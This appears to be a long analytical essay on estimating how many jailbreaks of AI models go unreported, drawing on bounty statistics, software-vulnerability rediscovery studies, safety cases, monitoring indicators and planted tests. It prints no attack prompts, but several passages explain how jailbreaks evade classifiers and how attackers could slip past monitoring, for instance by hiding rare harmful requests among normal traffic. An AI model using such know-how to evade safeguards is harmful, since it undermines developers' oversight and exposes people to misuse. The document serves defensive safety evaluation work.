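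Whichever teams are chosen, the estimate leaves out attacks that neither team could find or would submit. Adding 1,000 such jailbreaks to any of these examples would not change the two lists or their overlap. A developer that publishes an estimate should therefore describe it as the number of jailbreaks that people like the participants could find and would report.

### The chance that the next report is new

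A single bounty programme can use duplicate reports in a similar way. Suppose it has received 40 valid reports, and 12 techniques appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next report will contain a new technique at 12/40, or 30%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 40 reports at random and imagine that it arrived last. Its technique was new at that point only if no other report used it, which is true of 12 of the 40. This assumes that the next report will come from the same kind of people, searching in the same way. With only 40 reports, the real chance of a new technique could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

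A 30% chance of something new could mean very different numbers of unseen techniques. There might be 30, each with a 1% chance of being in the next report, or 3,000, each with a 0.01% chance. A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives an approximate minimum. If 12 techniques appeared exactly once and six appeared exactly twice, the minimum is 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen techniques. Like capture-recapture, the formula can't count attacks that no participant would report.

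The estimate also does not distinguish trivial techniques from dangerous ones. Suppose six of the 40 reports concern critical jailbreaks, and four of those six are the only report of their technique. The chance that the next critical report describes a new technique is then about 67%, compared with 24% (8 of 34) for less serious reports. Six reports are too few for a reliable figure, but critical jailbreaks may be much less thoroughly explored than the overall 30% suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework could provide the categories for this breakdown.

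Even within one severity level, the estimate applies only to the next report. A malicious group with different methods may be far more likely than a participant to find something new, and it won't report what it finds.

The programme's rules can also distort the result. Participants who know that only the first finder gets paid may never submit duplicates. Every technique would then appear once, and the estimated chance of a new technique would be 100% no matter how few remained. Fast patching has a similar effect, because a technique that stops working after two days has little time to produce a second report. A developer that patches faster could therefore see the estimate rise while its safeguards stay equally strong. A contest on a fixed version avoids the effect of patching.

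### How often people rediscover software flaws

There seems to be no published study of how often different people find the same jailbreak. Researchers have studied this for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and their results depend heavily on whose discoveries they compare.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied software flaws from a private collection. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The data ran from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The researchers did not name the collection's source.

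They checked how often someone else had found and publicly disclosed a flaw from the collection. CyberScoop gives the share as 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw remained secret for 6.9 years after its private discovery, but The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Severe flaws did not become public any faster than minor ones.

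If people rediscovered 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, about 56% would be public after 14 years instead of 40%. The figures come from different time intervals, so the comparison is rough. The gap may arise because people rediscover the easy flaws early and leave a growing share of hard ones, the same mixture that misled the two teams above.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the data set is small and may be unusual. It adds that the study measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about a rival finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret. A developer worried about people who find jailbreaks and don't report them has the same gap in its evidence.

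Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at more than 2,600 publicly known flaws and counted those that more than one party had found independently. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017. They compared this with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%.

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. People may find the same flaw at about the same time because they are examining the same new code or using the same new tool. Also, once a flaw is fixed, nobody can find it again, so rediscoveries would become rarer after a few weeks even if people kept searching just as hard. The measured rate is therefore probably lower than it would be if the flaws stayed open.

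In the July 2017 version of the paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency was using. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That would be a substantial overlap between the flaws attackers use and the flaws others find and keep secret, but the estimate depends on a guess about the size of a secret collection.

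The two studies are compatible. RAND's collection held flaws that someone had found privately and built exploits for, while Herr and colleagues counted overlap among flaws that people had disclosed. People who report flaws plausibly overlap more with each other than with people who keep their finds private, because they search the same popular products for similar rewards. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. Still, a high rate of duplicates among a developer's bounty reports doesn't show that participants have found the same share of criminals' jailbreaks.

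A low rate of rediscovery also has two possible explanations, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017). Flaws may be so numerous that two people seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. If there are 1,000 jailbreaks and two teams each find ten at random, the chance that they share any is only about 10%. The hours spent per find help distinguish the two explanations. If teams find new jailbreaks every day and never overlap, there are probably very many to find.

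### Whether patching uses up the supply

If a model has 20 jailbreaks and the developer patches ten, someone searching at random will need about twice as long to find one. If the model has 1,000, patching ten will lengthen the search by about 1%. Removing attacks through a bounty therefore helps less when many others remain.

Eric Rescorla raised this question about ordinary software in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*. He cites an argument that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in, because the attacker needs only one flaw. When he examined public records of software flaws, he couldn't rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years, though the data were noisy and fell well short of proving it. If the supply of flaws doesn't shrink, he argued, there is little reason to believe that finding and disclosing them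 reduces the total cost of break-ins.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence that reports of old flaws became less frequent over time. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, over seven and a half years and 15 releases. Of the 140 flaws that people reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since the start of the study. The decline was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these old flaws.

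The old code in OpenBSD stayed largely the same while people searched it, which made it possible to measure a decline in vulnerability reports. When a developer retrains its model or classifiers every few months, searchers have much less time with the same target. Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses, so a steady flow of jailbreak reports doesn't show whether the old weaknesses are running out.

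Reports can also decline because researchers lose interest. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) examined 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in one programme, and new programmes drew people away from older ones. The study recommends attracting more people, since each brings different skills. This suggests that fewer reports in the second year of a jailbreak bounty may mean only that the most capable participants have moved on. A developer can check by inviting a new group to attack the same version and comparing their finds per hour with the earlier group's.

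*Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* (Llanso and McNeil, 2018) combines data from several sources to estimate the share of a system's flaws that remain undiscovered. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would need consistent records from many models, and developers don't publish enough of them.

### What counts as the same jailbreak

Two people who find the same software flaw can usually point to the same piece of code. Two jailbreaks may share a disguise but use different wording, or combine several techniques of which only one is the same. The person who sorts the reports has to decide whether they match, and the decision can change the estimate completely. For the 40 reports above, the results might be:

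| What counts as one technique | Techniques seen once | Estimated chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | 40 | 100% |
| The same main technique | 12 | 30% |
| The same broad family of techniques | 1 | 2.5% |

Capture-recapture has the same weakness. If a stricter reviewer accepts only two of the four matches between the teams, the estimated total rises from 30 to 60.

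In practice, a developer can count two reports as the same if a patch trained on either one blocks both. To check this, the developer can train a trial patch on each report and test it on the others. The resulting count is closer to the number of separate repairs needed, which matters more to a developer than the number of prompts.

This definition has problems too, because a patch for one jailbreak may block a second while a patch for the second misses the first. The result also depends on the patching method. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, a text pattern was much worse than a retrained classifier at blocking altered attacks, so two reports could count as different if the developer uses a pattern but the same if it retrains a classifier. The developer should choose the method and the required block rate before sorting the reports.

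One patch can block many jailbreaks, so a developer may also block attacks it never learns about. In the two-team example, most of the 12 unseen jailbreaks may no longer work if they are all variations on techniques the developer has already patched. The patches may have little effect on new techniques, just as Sangfor's classifier improved only slightly on threats it had not yet been trained to stop.

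Unreported jailbreaks may also stop working when a company replaces the whole model. 0DIN reports that it had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. Even so, an unreported jailbreak probably stops working much sooner than the 6.9 years in the RAND study. But 0DIN tests models against catalogues of known attacks, and a developer may have trained its new safeguards on some of the same ones. An unreported technique is more likely to keep working on a new model.

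### Comparing reports with misuse

Capture-recapture can't give an estimate from the published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks to compare with AISI's. A developer could learn more by using its own staff as one of the teams. Suppose they find ten jailbreaks before a bounty opens. The developer should patch these in the live product but leave them unpatched in the isolated copy that participants attack. If participants find six of the ten, they have probably found about 60% of the jailbreaks that are as easy to find as those ten. The test won't show how many jailbreaks the staff would miss.

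One of the lists has to come from malicious users if the estimate is to cover them. When a developer bans accounts for misuse, its investigators can record the jailbreaks those accounts used and check how many of them bounty participants had independently reported. If the investigators identify 15 jailbreaks and participants had reported three, the programme covered 20% of those the developer caught in real misuse. If participants had reported 12, it would have covered 80%, and the assumption that the two groups search alike would be much more plausible.

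The comparison should include only techniques that participants had a chance to find before a patch stopped them, and it should exclude reports of techniques that the participant had seen someone else use. Even then, it will probably overstate the programme's coverage, because investigators are more likely to catch careless people using well-known techniques, and participants are also more likely to report those techniques. If the programme covers only 20% of the attacks that investigators caught, it probably covers even less of the rest.

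## Using the figures as indicators in a safety case

A developer can't count unreported jailbreaks, but it can decide in advance which changes in its own records should make it act. A safety case helps because it states the assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe enough to offer. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case for a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

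The argument has three parts. First, experts conclude that the assistant could add much risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. Second, the safeguards and quick repairs keep the added risk on that route below a threshold, such as a yearly amount of expected damage. Third, the developer keeps the safeguards in place as long as the model is available. Bounties and patches matter mostly to the second part.

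### From red-team effort to added risk

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. Red teamers try to get the guarded assistant to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards). The scores give a curve for each red teamer that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

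The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, it tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

An uplift model then converts the time into risk. For each situation, the developer calculates:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, so the integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

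The calculation treats the safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice would make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days. The novice then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the chance of success they would have reached in *r*/*Q* days without safeguards.

Take an invented project that needs 60 answers. With an unguarded assistant, a novice makes two requests a day and finishes in 30 days. The red-team results imply that evading the safeguards 60 times takes another 60 days, so the project takes 90. To keep the calculation simple, suppose an attempt has no chance of success before that point and a 10% chance afterwards. Novices make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage:

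| | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | $400 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | $50 million |

The guarded assistant adds $40 million a year. If the threshold is $100 million, the developer can release it, even though red teamers got past the safeguards. The argument depends only on evasion taking longer than most novices would tolerate.

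The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well. If 15% of novices were willing to spend 90 days, the added risk would be $140 million and the model would fail. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and suggest choosing values that overstate the risk. They also warn that overstating it too much will cause false alarms and burden the developer for no benefit.

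A safety case can take the cautious approach of treating the assistant as fully unguarded once its safeguards fail. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes a trial in which 24 people with no biology experience were asked to draft a plan related to biological weapons. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did not do better than the internet group by a statistically significant margin, while the group with the unguarded model did much better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks weaken a model this much.

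### Where patching enters

The developer in the example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks caught by its classifiers, posted online, or reported by bounty participants. An ordinary red-team test would underestimate how much these updates help. A real novice can use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time, but a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before any patch arrived.

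Clymer and colleagues have the test system patch itself every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. Experts estimated that a novice could benefit from at most three answers in a day.

If red teamers rarely find a jailbreak, the test will contain too few patches to judge how well the developer patches. The developer can then edit one jailbreak into many variants and give each to a different red teamer, who tries to keep getting answers as the patches arrive. Twenty variants give 20 results instead of one, but they all come from the same jailbreak, so they are poor evidence about how well the developer would patch an unrelated technique.

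The test may also make patching look better than it is. Red teamers submit their answers for grading, so the developer can learn of every success immediately. After release, it can patch only the jailbreaks it notices. The 24-hour cycle is also faster than Anthropic expected in May 2025. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Its plan allowed one to ten days for most fixes of this kind.

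If the estimated risk rises towards the threshold, the developer in the example has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because each attempt takes so long.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts only when it notices the danger, so it has about two months to notice. For harms that take only days, even immediate discovery could leave too little time. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

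### Assumptions and alarm levels

At least four assumptions in this argument can turn out to be false after release:

- Red-team effort resembles real effort. The people attacking the live model may be more skilled or more patient than the red team, or have better tools.
- The developer detects working jailbreaks, including those whose users keep quiet.
- A patch stops new versions of a technique as well as the examples in the report.
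- Techniques don't spread faster than fixes. One skilled person who posts a jailbreak can reduce the effort for every novice to almost nothing.

Engineers of self-driving vehicles face a similar problem, because a safety case written before release relies on guesses about road conditions. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to track safety performance indicators that would reveal violations of the safety case's claims, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

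A jailbreak indicator needs a formula, a data source, an alarm level and an action that the developer has chosen before seeing the result. The table does this for an invented developer whose experts attack the model for 400 hours a month:

| Assumption | Indicator and formula | Data source | Alarm level | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is realistic | Finds per expert hour: universal jailbreaks found ÷ hours experts spent | Usage logs and grading records | 3 or more finds in 400 hours | Repeat the red-team evaluation and recalculate the risk |
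| Jailbreaks are detected | Outside share: jailbreaks first learned of from outside ÷ all confirmed jailbreaks | Case records | 4 or more out of 10 | Give the missed techniques to the red team and recalculate the risk |
| Jailbreaks are detected | Planted-test detection: secret test attacks detected ÷ secret test attacks run | The testers' sealed list, compared with alerts | 11 or fewer out of 20 | Repair monitoring and search old conversations for the missed kinds of attack |
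| Patches generalise | Fresh-variant success: new variants that work after a patch ÷ new variants tried | Tests by people who did not build the patch | 9 or more out of 100 | Reopen the cases and stop describing them as fixed |
| Patches generalise | Repeat breaks: patched jailbreaks that work again within 90 days ÷ patched jailbreaks | Retests and new reports | 3 or more out of 10 | Change the design of the defence instead of adding more examples |
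| Fixes outpace spread | Exposure window: fix date − date of first working use, median and longest | Conversation searches and release records | Median over 7 days, or longest over 30 | Look for misuse during the window and recalculate the risk |
| Fixes outpace spread | Public exposure: days on which a public universal jailbreak works ÷ days in the month | Daily retests of posted jailbreaks | More than 6 days out of 30 | Block more borderline requests or restrict access until a fix works |

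The developer chose the levels by weighing false alarms against missed problems. At its last evaluation, experts found one universal jailbreak per 400 hours on average. If nothing has changed, they will still find three or more, enough to set off the alarm, in about 8% of months. If finding one has become four times as easy, the alarm will go off in about 76% of months. A level of two finds would catch more real changes, but it would also go off in about a quarter of normal months.

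Even with these levels, if the five indicators based on counts have false-alarm rates between 6% and 12% and vary independently, at least one will go off in more than a third of the months when nothing has really changed. An alarm should therefore start an investigation with a deadline. The developer can keep drastic steps, such as withdrawing the model, for cases where a new calculation puts the risk above the threshold.

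### How each figure can mislead

Finds per expert hour can fall because the best participants have left or run out of ideas. Clymer and colleagues suggest replacing contractors who perform much worse than their peers and hiring people who own no shares in the company, since shareholders have a reason to want the release to go ahead. A lower reward could also drive good participants away. Anthropic listed its top bounty as $45,000 in its February 2026 Risk Report and $35,000 in the March 2026 terms. A drop in finds after such a change would be hard to interpret.

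Human hours may also stop being the right measure. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission from its biological-weapons bounties in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. The result is self-reported, and Anthropic has not yet published the details. If criminals build similar tools, the safeguards could become much easier to break while finds per human hour stay the same. A developer should therefore record automated searches separately, with their cost.

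The share of jailbreaks found by outsiders falls if the developer's own team reports more minor ones. If outsiders found four of ten jailbreaks, their share is 40%. If the team then reports ten trivial jailbreaks, the share drops to 20%, even though the team still missed the same four techniques. The developer can prevent this by counting only jailbreaks above a set severity. The share also falls if outsiders sell their jailbreaks instead of publishing them. Anthropic pays threat-intelligence companies to look for jailbreaks on black markets, partly to learn whether they sell for more than its bounty pays.

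"Outside" also needs a careful definition. Amazon's report on Fable 5 clearly came from outside, but government testers are harder to classify. A sensible rule is to count testers as inside only if the safety case includes their hours. Weak jailbreaks are also worth tracking, because someone may improve them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two government institutes used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

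The success rate of fresh variants can look low because they resemble the training data, which is likely if the same language model writes both. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variants of earlier attacks from its 2024 test, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the attacks by date is a fairer test than splitting them randomly, but all the attacks came from one programme and nobody adapted them to the new classifier. The share of harmless requests blocked on an advanced biology test also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the developer should report false positives alongside this indicator.

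The number of recorded repeat breaks can fall because nobody tries again, or because staff record a modified attack as a new technique rather than a repeat. Someone who didn't handle the original case should decide whether the two attacks use the same technique.

The median exposure window shrinks when many easy cases come in, and the longest window can shrink when the developer keeps fewer old conversations to search. Both can also get longer when safety improves. For example, a developer with a better search tool may discover that people had been using a jailbreak for weeks before the date it first recorded, and it shouldn't respond by searching less.

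Public exposure reflects how often new jailbreaks appear, which patch times do not. If a public universal jailbreak appears every 20 days and each works for two days, one is available about one day in ten. If they appear every ten days, the share doubles to one day in five, even though the developer patches just as fast. But public exposure would fall to zero if every jailbreaker kept their techniques private.

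### Planted tests

All of these indicators except planted tests depend on somebody finding or reporting an attack. In a planted test, the developer has an independent team run working jailbreaks through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the staff who handle alerts, and record each one in a sealed list. After a set time, such as seven days, someone compares the list with the alerts. An attack counts as detected only if monitoring flagged it and staff recognised it as a jailbreak. The developer can use the share detected to estimate what proportion of similar attacks by real users it would notice.

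Suppose the team runs 20 attacks in a month and the developer detects 14. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. The team would need about 80 attacks to narrow that interval to roughly ten points either way. With 20 attacks a month, an alarm set to go off at 11 or fewer detections would do so in about 11% of months if the true rate stayed at 70%, and in about 75% if it fell to 50%.

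The interval accounts only for chance variation in results from the kinds of attacks the team used. Suppose 14 of the 20 attacks used public techniques, and the developer detected 12 of them (86%). The other six used techniques the team had invented, and the developer detected two (33%). A team that chose only public techniques would report a much higher rate for the same monitoring system.

People with undisclosed attacks may use methods unlike those of either group. Monitoring learns from past attacks, so it tends to recognise similar ones, and even many tests with known techniques can't show how often it misses different ones. Real attackers may also behave differently from testers, for example by sending one harmful request a week among hundreds of normal ones.

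It helps to choose testers who did not build the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends this because people who work together may share blind spots. Its approach also gives the red team extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. A developer could hire a different team each quarter and report the result for new techniques separately, but that result would still cover only techniques that professional testers thought of.

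The detection rate can rise while monitoring gets worse. Testers may reuse old attacks, or staff may learn to recognise the test accounts. Monitoring may also flag so many conversations that staff stop reading most alerts carefully after the test. The developer should therefore publish the number of false alerts alongside the detection rate.

Checking whether monitoring catches bounty participants, as Anthropic aims to do, is a version of the test that takes fewer resources. But participants attack a separate copy of the model through known accounts, so they are easier to detect than attackers in ordinary traffic would be.

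A developer also has to want the information. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring, the slower review of past conversations, for chemical and biological risks because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". This removes one way of noticing jailbreaks that nobody reports, though it may be a sensible use of staff. Anthropic still listed offline monitoring as one layer of Fable 5's cyber safeguards after the model's return.

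### One month's figures

The invented developer collects these figures for a 30-day month:

| Indicator | Result | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds per expert hour | 1 find in 400 hours | No |
| Outside share | 4 out of 10 | Yes |
| Planted-test detection | 14 out of 20 | No |
| Fresh-variant success | 3 out of 100 | No |
| Repeat breaks | 1 out of 10 | No |
| Exposure window | Median 3 days, longest 41 | Yes, for the longest |
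| Public exposure | 4 days out of 30 | No |

The developer would usually announce, truthfully, that it paid for one universal jailbreak and typically fixed reports within two days, but neither fact would lead it to take any action.

The two alarms have the same cause. Another company reported a jailbreak that the red team had missed, and the developer fixed it two days later. A search of old conversations then showed that someone had been using it for 39 days before the report. If the developer had taken its full month to respond, 69 of the roughly 90 days in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues would have passed.

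Following the table, the developer gives the technique to its red team, which adapts it to the patched safeguards. After ten days of testing, the developer estimates that getting 60 answers past the safeguards now takes 35 days instead of 60 days. The whole project takes 65 days, and the experts think 12% of novices would spend that long. Expected damage is 10 × 12% × 10% × $1 billion, or $120 million a year. Subtracting the $10 million expected without any assistant leaves an added risk of $110 million, which is above the threshold.

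That estimate is far from certain. If the experts had said 10% of novices instead of 12%, the added risk would be $90 million and the model would still pass. But the developer promised in the safety case to use cautious estimates, so it can't switch to a lower one just because the first result is inconvenient. It has to bring the risk down within a month or restrict access.

The developer first blocks more borderline requests in the affected subject and limits the most sensitive help to customers whose identity it has verified. Meanwhile, it trains a new classifier on the technique and its variants. When the red team attacks the new version, the estimated evasion time rises to 50 days. The project would then take 80 days, 7% of novices would persist, and the added risk falls to $60 million. The developer lifts the temporary limits and adds the missed technique to its planted tests. If the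 estimated added risk had still been above $100 million on day 30, the developer would have had to withdraw the most sensitive help from verified customers too.

### Triggers in published frameworks

Anthropic has published something close to a threshold for action. Version 2.2 of its safety policy required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for biological and similar weapons to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It would consider costly remedies if they were available far more often.

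One day in five to ten is 37 to 73 days a year, but someone who needed help for weeks or months, which was Anthropic's main concern, would keep losing access. The figure is much less reassuring about someone who could get a useful plan in one day. It also leaves out private jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy one well before bounty participants and people who post jailbreaks found it too. This assumes that attackers search in similar ways to those groups.

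The same report lists other things to monitor, including the number of active bounty participants and differences in safeguards between products. If a change could materially weaken the argument, a senior officer must investigate and take appropriate corrective action within 30 days. The report sets no numerical threshold for most of these items, and it describes responses such as stronger classifiers or larger rewards as examples rather than commitments. Anthropic therefore keeps much of the decision about when and how to respond to its own judgment.

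Anthropic has since updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. The company now puts most of what used to go into safeguards reports into regular Risk Reports.

Guidance from outside the companies has focused on process. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that work as a step-by-step plan, and Clymer and colleagues built their example on it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, calls for developers to explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings, and for a separate assessment of each major way of offering a model, since the safeguards may differ.

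CNAS proposes that the US government match its response to the severity of a jailbreak. The options range from a patch, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. It also wants government agencies to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The agencies and developers could compare figures like those in the table above at these meetings.

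Anthropic's experience shows that a safety case can fail in a place that jailbreak indicators don't cover. In May 2025, the company said it was testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products, yet its biological classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms from that month until April 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. Payouts, patch times and exposure windows would have looked normal throughout. A single planted request on those platforms, with no jailbreak, would probably have exposed the gap.
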